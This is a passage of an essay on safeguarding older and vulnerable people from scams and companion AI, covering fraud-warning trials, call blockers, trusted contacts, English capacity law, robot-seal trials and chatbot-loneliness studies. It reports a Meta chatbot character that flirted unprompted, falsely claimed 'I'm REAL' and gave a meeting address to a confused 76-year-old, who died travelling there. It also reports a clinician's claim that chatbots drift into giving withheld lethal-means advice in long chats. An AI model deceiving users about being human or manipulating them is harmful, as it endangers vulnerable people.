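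An experiment with 895 people who had already fallen for fraud came closer to real life. Older volunteers phoned them from a call centre run by AARP (Stanford Center on Longevity, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*). The volunteers warned them about the fraud they would later be tested with, warned them about a different one, or just asked about television (*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*). Two or four weeks later, the same people got a call with a mock fraud. Both warnings helped. More people refused outright if they had been warned about that exact fraud, but the effect of that warning seemed to weaken with time, while the effect of the other did not.

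The strongest trial measured whether fraud victims paid scammers again. American postal inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to known fraudsters and normally return them to the sender without explanation. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, used the return addresses to find 2,253 recent victims and assigned them at random to three groups, which DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*. One group got a letter saying they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again. Another got the letter and five more mailings, two weeks apart, which encouraged them to see themselves as "fraud fighters". The rest got no mailings. For four months, the inspectors watched for new payments from the same addresses.

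The repeated mailings cut the share of victims who paid again by five percentage points (p = 0.029), a relative drop of 22.4%. This implies that about 22% of the untreated group paid again, compared with about 17% of those who got the mailings. The campaign would have to reach about 20 households to keep one from paying again. The p-value implies a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 9.5 points for the reduction. The single letter cut repeat payments by 8.6%, or about two points, which a trial of this size can't distinguish from zero.

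The inspectors could see only payments they intercepted, so a victim who moved on to a telephone scammer would count as a success. The trial also can't show whether the mailings worked because of their number or their content. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded the trial, according to the final report by Langton, Preble and colleagues, *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*. Drawing on the trial, Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, advise social workers to be firm about the risk without blaming the victim, and to remind people that they can help others who are targeted.

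Scammers can counter a warning because they are talking to the person when it appears. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee for an advisory group of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that warnings given at the moment of decision often fail. In one study it cites, people buying gift cards for scammers saw the warning signs in the shop, but the scammers had told them to ignore the signs. In an older AARP study, people who had made up their own plan for ending a sales call were less receptive to a staged fraud later. The families who explored Character.AI together made a similar plan when they agreed on an exit line.

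### Blocking the call

A call blocker doesn't rely on anyone's memory. In 2019 and 2020 National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, gave out free units that plug into a landline and screen callers against a list of people the user trusts. The government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport paid for them. National Trading Standards' *Call Blocking 2019* (2021) reports that 1,084 installed units blocked 98,701 of 99,194 scam or nuisance calls, or over 99%.

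That percentage is less informative than it looks. The 99,194 calls are exactly the total of 283,700 minus those from "invited" callers, so the project seems to have counted every uninvited call as a scam or a nuisance. That could include a call from a hospital using an unfamiliar number.

Before their call blockers were installed, 228 applicants said they had lost money to scam calls, and the 76 who gave an amount had lost £547,012 in total. Three months after installation, all 529 people the team reached by phone reported no losses. National Trading Standards' *Free call blockers for victims of scam and nuisance phone calls* reports that in an earlier pilot with 214 users, 31% had lost money before installation and 1% afterwards.

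Neither project had a comparison group. People tend to apply for a blocker after a bad spell, and some would have had quieter months anyway. About half the households with units didn't take part in the three-month survey, and someone who had been defrauded again might well avoid the call or hide the loss. Still, if the earlier losses all fell within six months, about 55 of the 529 would have lost money in three months at the old rate. The reported number was zero, so the blockers probably prevented some fraud.

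National Trading Standards also claims that the 2019–20 project saved £32 for every £1 spent. This assumes that each household would otherwise have lost £3,028 a year for 4.4 years. That yearly figure is six times the declared losses per household. You get the same £3,028 if you assume that the 152 victims who gave no figure lost as much on average as the 76 who did, then double the total, presumably to turn six months into a year. With only the declared losses and no doubling, the saving would be about £5 for every £1. One person accounted for £100,000 of those losses and may not have that much left to lose.

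The project's wellbeing results are also weaker than National Trading Standards suggests. Average scores rose in three months from 21.1, well below the national average of 25.2, to 26, and National Trading Standards attributes the rise to the blockers. But Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke (2020), who analysed the data for it at Bournemouth University, say in *Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being* that the study can't establish cause and effect. Only 181 of the 770 people who filled in the first questionnaire also completed the second.

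Most applicants (61%) wanted the call blocker for themselves, but family members made 26% of the applications. Surrey County Council's *Stop telephone scammers this Christmas* encourages relatives to support a vulnerable person in applying, which is better than applying without their knowledge. The device can be set to let through only trusted callers, and it can also block outgoing calls to particular numbers. An older woman can use the list of trusted callers to screen her own calls, but if her son writes it, he controls who can reach her.

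The call blocker can't help with a scammer whom the user wants to hear from. A man who has spent three months courting the widow online would be on her list of trusted callers. The blocker can't help with a companion app either, because she opens it herself.

### Staff who notice

A bank clerk is sometimes the last person who can stop a payment. AARP's training course, BankSafe, teaches bank and credit-union staff to spot exploitation and act on it. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) describes a six-month pilot in 11 states with more than 1,800 employees. Trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts ($865 per employee), compared with $54,384 ($70 per employee) for untrained staff.

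One customer accounts for most of the difference in savings between trained and untrained staff. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that this person avoided losing $500,000. The customer must have dealt with a trained employee, since the untrained group saved far less than that in total. Without that case, trained staff saved about $385 each, which is still five or six times as much as untrained staff. Trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, a result that one large case can't distort. AARP designed the course and ran the pilot in partnership with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology, and the AARP employee who directs BankSafe co-wrote the report. The results concern suspected exploitation, so the savings could include money that a customer wanted to give away.

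According to Next Avenue, a family member was the perpetrator in 70% of the cases in which staff saved money. Staff may catch relatives more easily than strangers, so this figure may not apply to all fraud. But it is a good reason to let the older person choose who gets involved, rather than making a relative the default safeguard.

### Naming someone in advance

Under FINRA's Rule 4512, an American brokerage firm must make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult it may call if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer. The firm may also ask that person about the customer's health, or whether someone holds power of attorney. The customer can decline to name anyone and still open the account. The trusted contact gets no power to trade, withdraw money or make decisions.

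Rule 2165 allows, but does not require, a firm to delay a suspicious payment. The customer must be 65 or over, or have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests, and the firm must reasonably believe that someone is exploiting them. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it if its own review supports the suspicion. The firm must tell the customer and the trusted contact about the hold within two business days, but it can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

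The customer decides who gets the call and can change the name later, but doesn't decide whether the firm pauses a payment. A hold overrides an adult's wishes for a few weeks, and a 70-year-old who really wants to lend her nephew $40,000 may find it insulting. The rule limits that intrusion by making holds temporary and allowing them only when the firm has specific grounds for suspicion.

No trial appears to have compared customers who named a contact with similar customers who didn't, so nobody knows how much money the system saves. The nearest evidence is AARP's statement, in a release about gift-card fraud, that people avoid losing money more than half the time when a third party steps in. The FTC committee cites research suggesting that having someone to talk to can help, perhaps because it breaks the emotional pressure. Neither finding comes from a randomized study, and third parties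 may be more likely to notice clumsier scams.

### Trusted contacts in ChatGPT

OpenAI adapted the idea for adult ChatGPT users in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. Detection, human review and the short message without a transcript work much as they do in the alerts for parents. But ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers aim to finish within an hour.

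The user can remove their trusted contact at any time. The contact can also withdraw, though OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that a request through its support team can take up to a week. The feature works only on personal accounts. OpenAI launched it without any results on whether it helps.

The arrangement gives the user more control than ChatGPT's alerts for teenagers do, because she picks the contact and learns that a conversation is under review before anyone else hears about it. But it covers much less than a brokerage's trusted contact does, because OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* limits notifications to talk of suicide. If the widow told ChatGPT that she was about to send £5,000 to a fiancé she had never met, nobody would get a message.

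Letting an older adult remove her contact at once protects her from a controlling relative, but scammers who coach people to ignore warning signs could also coach them to remove a contact. To guard against this, the system could let her choose during setup to have the contact notified of any removal.

### Older people and companion devices

There is little evidence on older people and companion AI, partly because few of them use it. Pew found that 1% use chatbots for companionship, so a survey of 1,000 older people would include about ten who do.

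The best-known programme is in New York, where the state's Office for the Aging has given older residents ElliQ since 2022. ElliQ is a talking tabletop device made by Intuition Robotics that starts conversations and suggests activities. In 2023 the office announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, but that figure came from the programme itself, not an independent trial. It could mean that 95% of respondents felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%. People who disliked the device had probably sent it back or stopped answering questions about it. A fair test would offer ElliQ to a random half of a waiting list and ask everyone on the list about loneliness six months later, including those who had unplugged the device.

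A good result from such a test would help a worried daughter judge how much her mother might lose by giving up the device, but it wouldn't show whether relatives should supervise it.

### The widow and her daughter

The widow calls her companion character Arthur. She talks to him for two hours most evenings and pays £15 a month. She has missed her Thursday bridge game three weeks running. Her daughter suspects that Arthur is replacing her mother's friends, and that a real person may be behind him and will eventually ask for money.

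She could take the tablet away "for repair", or log in while her mother is in the garden. Either decision belongs to her mother.

So the daughter asks her mother about Arthur and about bridge. Her mother says she likes having someone to tell about her day. She has missed bridge because the friend who drove her has given up her car, not because of Arthur. The daughter finds her another lift.

Her mother agrees that the money is still a risk. She writes her own rule on a card and props it by the tablet: "Nobody I met on a screen gets money until I've rung Susan and slept on it." They reread the card every three months, when they go through the bills, because a single warning may lose its effect within half a year. Her mother also reads the rule aloud at bridge, where two of the others have had strange calls. This gives her the same role as the postal campaign's "fraud fighters".

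The widow doesn't want her daughter Susan reading her chats, and Susan accepts that. The widow asks her bank whether she can name someone for staff to ring about an odd payment. She chooses her niece, because Susan will inherit the house and her mother would rather keep the inheritance separate from the job of checking payments. Susan is a little hurt, but it's a sensible choice.

In the spring the widow pays £120 for a year of Arthur's premium voice. Her daughter thinks it's a waste of money and says so once. The widow can afford it and knows what she has bought. A transfer to a stranger would be a reason to ring the niece and the bank that day. If the widow couldn't remember making the payment, or kept buying the same subscription, her daughter would need to find out whether her mother could still make these decisions.

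## Adults whose capacity is impaired

If the widow buys the same subscription to Arthur three times in a month and can't remember doing it, Susan has a reason to ask whether her mother can still decide whether to buy it. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so asking whether her mother "has capacity" in general won't help. Her mother may be able to decide whether to talk to Arthur but not to keep track of the payments, and she may manage the payments at eleven in the morning but not at nine at night.

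Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. The relevant information depends on the decision, so more people can decide for themselves when there are fewer facts to understand.

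### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

In supported decision-making, Susan would help her mother decide. She could explain the subscription in short sentences at her mother's best time of day, put the three payments side by side on paper, and discuss it again the next morning. In substitute decision-making, Susan or a court would decide instead.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else and obliges countries to provide the support they need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities monitors the treaty, and its *General comment No. 1* (2014) counts any system that removes someone's legal capacity, even for a single decision, as substitute decision-making. The committee has recommended that individual countries abolish guardianship and replace it with support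 that respects a person's "will and preferences" (recommendations compiled by the International Disability Alliance, 2025).

English law doesn't meet that standard, because a court can find that someone lacks capacity to make a particular decision and then make it for them in their best interests. The committee has a good reason for its position, since a finding of incapacity can become an excuse for not trying very hard to help. But support is sometimes not enough. If the widow can't remember that she has already paid, no explanation will help her weigh that fact, and the app will keep charging the widow unless Susan acts.

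The two approaches can still lead to different outcomes. Susan thinks Arthur is a waste of money, so she might decide that cancelling him is in her mother's best interests. If she started from what her mother has always wanted, company in the evening and no debts, she would be more likely to keep Arthur and move the payments to a prepaid card with £20 on it.

### What a person must understand to go online

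In February 2019 Mr Justice Cobb, sitting in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity, ruled in the cases of two people with learning disabilities. Garden Court Chambers' *Re A* (2019), a summary by barristers, describes both cases. Mr A, 21, lived in supported housing. He had sent intimate photos of himself, searched compulsively for pornography, including on illegal sites, and contacted many men, some of them known sex offenders. Miss B, in her thirties, lived with her family. She had sent strangers intimate photos and her address, and had begun an online relationship with a convicted sex offender.

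The judge treated internet and social media use as a decision of its own, separate from decisions about care or about whom to meet. He worried that folding it into those decisions would take away too much freedom in something very important to disabled people. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Re A* (2019), which reproduces the key paragraphs, a person must be able to understand that:

- whatever they share could reach strangers, and they might not know or be able to stop it
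- privacy settings on some sites can limit this (they needn't know how the settings work)
- rude or offensive material may upset other people
- people they meet online may not be who they say they are, and a "friend" may not be friendly
- some of those people may lie to them, exploit them or want to harm them
- looking at or sharing extremely offensive material may be a crime.

The list predates the current companion apps and assumes that the other party is a person. Someone assessing whether the widow can decide about Arthur should at least add that he is a computer program and may say untrue things, including that he is real.

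The judge heard argument about whether people must also understand that internet use can harm them psychologically, and decided not to require it. He accepted that it can be addictive, but thought many users with capacity never consider this or don't care. By that reasoning, Susan's mother doesn't lack capacity just because she doesn't realise how much she depends on Arthur. This is fair to her, since nobody tests her neighbours on it. It also means that emotional dependence, one of the main worries about companion AI, gives a caregiver no legal ground to take over. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A* (2019), a commentary by another group of barristers, two of whom had acted in the case, accepts that one might choose a different list but praises the judge for giving his reasons openly.

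Mr A lacked capacity on this test, and the judge approved a plan that combined several kinds of supervision. Mr A could use one of the care provider's iPads for a limited time each day with some supervision. His own phone had a spending cap and no internet access, and he had agreed that staff could check its messages every day. This sensible plan leaves him some access and clearly limits what staff may do. But a court approves such a plan on the evidence before it and doesn't test it in an experiment, so the judgment doesn't show other carers how much harm the plan prevented.

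The Transparency Project, which explains court cases to the public, pointed out that the court can decide only for adults who lack capacity, and that many vulnerable people have capacity. It was objecting to the Times headline about the rulings, "Social workers can stop vulnerable people using social media". A carer therefore can't rely on Re A to justify turning off the Wi-Fi just because a resident seems gullible.

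### The harm in removing every risk

Miss B also failed the test, but the judge made only an interim declaration. Carers first had to offer her practical help to gain capacity. If that did not work, they would need to think carefully about how to limit or supervise her internet use without restricting her more than necessary.

She spent much of her time watching television, had little company outside her family, and used her phone to talk to people. Taking the phone away would have stopped the strangers from reaching her, but it would also have cut off most of her social life and kept her from learning to recognise when someone was lying. People who work in disability services call the alternative positive risk-taking, which means helping someone take worthwhile risks because avoiding all risk would make their life poorer.

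A carer could sit with her while a chatbot character asks for her address, and practise refusing with her. She could then use the chatbot alone for a short time and talk about it with the carer afterwards. If she can explain a month later why she didn't give her address, she has begun to show the understanding that the court asks for.

The argument has limits. She may learn something from a bad date with a dishonest man, but the harm from a night with a violent one would outweigh any lesson. Mr A also risked committing crimes, and a prosecution would have restricted his freedom far more than the iPad rule did.

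Carers can also contribute to the problem. The judge was told that Miss B's father could be verbally abusive and set limits she didn't welcome, and that her boyfriend contacted her persistently on WhatsApp. He made no finding on these claims. He accepted that both men influenced her, but found that her impairment was the more important reason she couldn't make these decisions. The Act applies only if an impairment causes the inability to decide. A woman who gives up her phone because she is afraid of her father may still be able to decide about it.

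The judge noted that Miss B could decide where to live but not what care she should have, even if she chose to live with somebody who wouldn't look after her. He called such results anomalies but applied the law anyway. The alternative, declaring someone incapable of everything because they are incapable of one thing, would be worse.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Families often have to act before anyone has assessed the person's capacity. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025, at 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

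*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes how Wongbandue began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta. The character flirted with him from the start, though he never asked for romance. It suggested meeting, and he asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a New York address and a door code.

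On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda told him he no longer knew anyone in the city. Their daughter, Julie, tried to talk him out of it by phone. Linda took him on an errand, got him chatting with the neighbours, and finally hid his phone. That evening his son called the police, who told Linda they couldn't stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry an AirTag, a small tracking device. He left at 8:45 p.m., hurrying for a train, and fell about half an hour later near a car park, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later.

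Within one day, the family tried talking to him, distracting him, restricting him and tracking him, without knowing whom he was going to meet. Linda suspected robbers. They found the messages the next day, at the top of his Messenger inbox.

Monitoring would probably have helped more than anything they tried. The whole conversation is about a thousand words long and takes five minutes to read. If Wongbandue had agreed to let Linda look through his inbox with him once a week, she might well have seen it in time, though the report doesn't give the number of days the chat lasted. Even then, he might not have believed her.

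Hiding the phone came too late, because he already had the address. Taking it away months earlier might have saved him, but messaging friends in Thailand was his main social life outside the family. A caregiver could also have offered to drive him to the address the next day, though that is much easier to think of now than it was that evening. The choice would still have been his, and he would have had company when he found that there was no Billie.

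The AirTag worked as intended. The family watched it move, and Linda was about to collect him when it showed him at a hospital. With a tracker, a caregiver can find someone who is lost but can't stop him from falling. One death isn't enough to tell whether trackers reduce injuries on average. A useful trial would give them to half of a group of people who wander, then count falls and hours missing in both halves. It would also need to check whether families with trackers let people go out more, since that could increase falls while improving their lives.

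The family received no alert either. An alert like the one ChatGPT sends to trusted contacts wouldn't have warned them, because it covers only talk of suicide.

The software also misled him when he was trying to protect himself. One item on the English court's list is that people online may not be who they say they are, and Wongbandue seems to have suspected this, since he kept asking. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, next to a blue check mark that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

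Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't people at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The rule would have added little here, since the chat was short and already began with a notice. An expert in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosure helps most users much, because they already know what they are talking to, but notes that this case shows some users don't. A truthful answer to a direct question would help those users more than a banner. Julie thought her father would probably have been deterred if the character hadn't said it was real.

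Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots may claim to be real people. It said only that the character wasn't Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had promoted an earlier version of it, and didn't claim to be her. After Reuters asked about its internal rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. It kept those allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults, and the rules didn't restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates. Later changes, reported in The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, protect teenagers but wouldn't help a confused man of 76. According to the article, Meta hadn't published its revised guidelines.

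### A robot seal, with and without a carer

Researchers have tested companion objects in dementia care far more rigorously than companion chatbots. PARO, a robot that looks like a young harp seal and is the size of a newborn baby, is the best-studied. It moves its flippers, blinks, makes seal noises and responds to touch and voice. Unlike a chatbot, it can't claim to be a real person, but its trials are relevant to whether a carer needs to be present.

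Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran the largest of the three trials below and deliberately left the carer out. A research assistant handed over the seal with a short script, left, and came back fifteen minutes later. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, put the seal on a table in the common room and told staff to intervene only if someone monopolised it. In the Norwegian trial by Jøranson and colleagues, trained nurses led group sessions. All three trials randomised whole homes or units.

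| Trial | Residents | Sessions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moyle and colleagues, Australia | 415 in 28 homes | Alone, 15 minutes, three times a week for 10 weeks | The same seal with its robotics disabled, or usual care | More looking and talking than with the disabled seal, but no clear difference in mood or agitation; small gains over usual care |
| Jøranson and colleagues, Norway | 60 in 10 units | Nurse-led groups, 30 minutes, twice a week for 12 weeks | Usual care | No clear difference at the end; less agitation and depression three months later |
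| Inoue and colleagues, Japan | 85 in 6 homes | In the common room, one hour, for a month | Three sessions a week against one | Less burden on staff with three; no clear difference in residents' symptoms |

In the Australian trial, the average resident with a working seal looked at it more than about 73% of residents with a disabled seal looked at theirs. Compared with usual care, the working seal had a tiny effect on agitation in the video recordings (0.12 standard deviations). Staff ratings of agitation showed no difference, though many staff didn't fill in the forms. Most of the effects were gone five weeks after the sessions stopped. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy is an adequate substitute when money is short, and that the seal shouldn't replace staff time.

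In the early weeks, anger rose slightly in the groups with a seal. In the videos, a few residents were angry because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away. A carer in the room could have dealt with all of these problems, which are the clearest sign in the trial that a carer's presence would be useful.

The Norwegian trial doesn't show that the nurses caused the improvement. The groups didn't differ clearly when the sessions ended, and the difference three months later was only just statistically significant for agitation (p = .048), so it may be a delayed benefit or chance. The comparison residents also got neither the seal nor the extra time with a nurse, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* pooled this trial with one by Moyle's team and found a modest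 reduction in agitation (0.32 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61). Across four trials, it found no effect on depression.

Staff in the Japanese trial reported less burden from residents' symptoms when the seal came three times a week than when it came once (a difference of 3.29 points, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). They presumably knew how often it came, and with only six homes, a good month at one home could explain the difference. The trial stopped early because of the pandemic, and every home got the seal, so it can't show that the seal is better than no seal. One of the researchers developed PARO and works for the company behind it, though he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting and analyzing the data. If the finding is right, three quiet hours a week may be what helped the staff, and it would be useful to know how they spent them.

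*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, another review, describes an analysis in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from the seal. The residents who most need calming may therefore benefit least from being left alone with it.

None of these trials compared the same object with and without a carer, so they don't show how much a carer adds. A trial could measure this by comparing four groups of care homes: the seal alone, the seal with a nurse, a soft toy with a nurse, and a nurse alone. If the last three groups did equally well, care homes should spend the money on nurses.

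These trials offer a good model for consent. In Australia, residents who could consent did so themselves and relatives consented for the rest, but the team also asked each resident to agree before every session. A daughter who has lawfully taken charge of her father's tablet can do the same by asking him each evening whether he wants to talk to the character and accepting a no.

### Letting someone believe the machine cares

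PARO learns its name and becomes more affectionate as someone uses it. A resident with dementia may believe that it loves her or that it is alive. Carers disagree about whether to let her believe this.

The case for letting her believe the affection is real is that the belief comforts her, even if it's mistaken. Correcting her may upset her, and if she forgets the correction, repeating it may upset her again. Carers face the same problem with a woman who asks when her dead husband will be home, and many change the subject. The belief in the affection may not be firm anyway. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and somebody stroking a robot seal may be half pretending.

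The first objection is that a carer who encourages the belief disrespects her by treating her as someone whose grasp of the truth no longer matters, which she might have hated when she was well. Encouraging it also makes her easier to neglect, since relatives may visit less if the seal seems to keep her happy. She can also act on the belief. With a toy seal, that means little more than giving it a blanket and perhaps some fish, but Wongbandue went out at night to catch a train because of his false belief.

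The Australian trial weakens the case for deception. Residents' mood and agitation were about the same whether or not the seal responded to them, so much of the comfort may come from holding something soft. If so, a care home can offer that comfort without a machine that acts as if it loves them. The same may not be true of a chatbot, whose appeal lies in what it says.

Wongbandue's family made a distinction that works fairly well. Linda said she could accept AI that helped older people out of a slump. Julie didn't mind that the character told her father what he wanted to hear, but she asked, "why did it have to lie?" A carer can leave a harmless belief alone and needn't say at every session that the seal is a machine. But if the person sincerely asks whether it's real, they deserve a truthful answer, given kindly. Software should give the same answer every time, because a chatbot is worse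 than a carer at judging whether a question is sincere or part of a game, and it can't see warning signs such as a suitcase in the hall.

Unlike most carers who face this question, Susan can still discuss it with her mother. On a good morning, she could ask what her mother would want if she ever came to think that Arthur was a man. Her mother might say to leave her be, as long as he never costs more than the prepaid card and never asks her to go anywhere. Or she might say that she'd rather be told.

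## Whether the findings carry over to interactive AI

Susan can ask her mother how she'd like to be treated, but nobody appears to have tested which kind of supervision works best with a companion like Arthur. The review *Family-school autonomy support for children’s responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* describes the research on how families handle children's AI use as thin and largely descriptive. Three of the four studies it covers questioned parents rather than children, and none was a trial.

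The argument for relying on older research goes roughly like this:

1. Supervision has reduced harm by cutting a person's exposure, by changing how they interpret what they see, or by telling the caregiver what is going on.
2. Companion AI harms people through how much they use it, what they take it to be, and what they keep secret.
3. So limits, talk and monitoring should reduce the harm from companion AI too.

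The conclusion doesn't follow from statements 1 and 2 alone. It also requires that caregivers can change exposure, interpretation and secrecy about as easily with interactive AI as with non-interactive media. A television program stays the same after a mother tells her son not to believe it, but an AI's replies can change in response to what he tells it.

Statement 1 is also weaker than it sounds. The benefits in the television trials were small or measured only briefly, and the link between disclosure and staying out of trouble was modest. Even if these findings carried over fully to interactive AI, a caregiver would have little reason to expect much larger benefits.

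### Whether less use means less harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

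None of the assignments made a significant difference. Each mode had about 327 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference between modes of less than about 0.2 standard deviations.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result alarmed people, but the researchers hadn't randomised how much participants used the chatbot, so heavy use could have caused loneliness or resulted from it. Two of the four outcomes, dependence and problematic use, also tend to go with heavy use almost by definition. Fang herself, in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, and noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

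The trial therefore gives the father of the 14-year-old no reason for or against a one-hour limit. Testing the limit would require assigning it at random.

Longer studies haven't settled whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, but only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey.

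In 2026, two research groups ran experiments that randomly varied people's use of AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American adults, all daily ChatGPT users, to give up AI assistants, about half for fourteen days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

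The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, which means the average person who stopped was less lonely than about 54% of that group. They also saw more people in person. Their mood and general well-being didn't measurably change. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so companionship can't explain much of the result. Some described asking relatives for recipes or talking ideas over with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. A caregiver who worries only about companion apps may overlook a small downside of assistant AI.

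A time limit, however, is a different treatment from total abstinence. Heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users did, which counts against judging harm by minutes of use. People who had had their accounts longer did gain more. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of daily time, and participants reported that time themselves.

The participants also knew what they had given up. Two weeks later, those who had stopped longer reported using much less AI than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no significant difference. If they overstated how far they had cut back, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt. The trial also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

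Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants. In a sample that large, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, so the increase in loneliness may have been small. Participants also rated their conversations as enjoyable, so a person's fondness for a chatbot is poor evidence that it's doing them good.

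Smaller trials found less. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social lives. A trial of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the difference Zhao and colleagues found. This trial also compared the chatbot with another solitary activity on a screen, while the French comparison group carried on as usual.

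UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which first-year students texted with a chatbot, texted with another student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased bad moods more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

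For adults, cutting back on AI probably helps a little, and it probably helps more if they spend that time with another person. The same may be true for a child whose parent removes the app, but none of these trials included children, and none tested a daily cap.

Limiting the length of a single conversation may also have a benefit that limiting television never had. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025), Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a mental health nonprofit, says that things "start to degrade" in long interactions, and that chatbots may eventually give advice about lethal means that they are supposed to withhold. This is a clinician's observation, not a measurement, but if it's right, two half-hour chats are safer than one lasting an hour, provided the second starts afresh.

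### Whether talk can change what the chatbot seems to be

Television researchers studied whether a parent's comment could change how a child sees a violent scene. For AI companions, the corresponding question is whether a parent's comment could change a child's belief that the companion cares about her.

In the closest experiment with minors, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025, *I am here for you*) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two written chats about a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was affectionate ("I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime"). In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

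Children more often preferred the affectionate version of the chatbot, while parents were more likely than their children to choose the neutral one. The children rated the affectionate version as more human (4.03 against 3.30 on a five-point scale) and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). Children who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children.

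Plain speech may make an AI seem less helpful, although Kim and colleagues conclude that both styles seemed about equally helpful. The gap in average helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) is larger than the gap in trust (3.95 against 3.64), which they do count as a difference. The children were also reading somebody else's chat, which is very different from confiding in an AI themselves.

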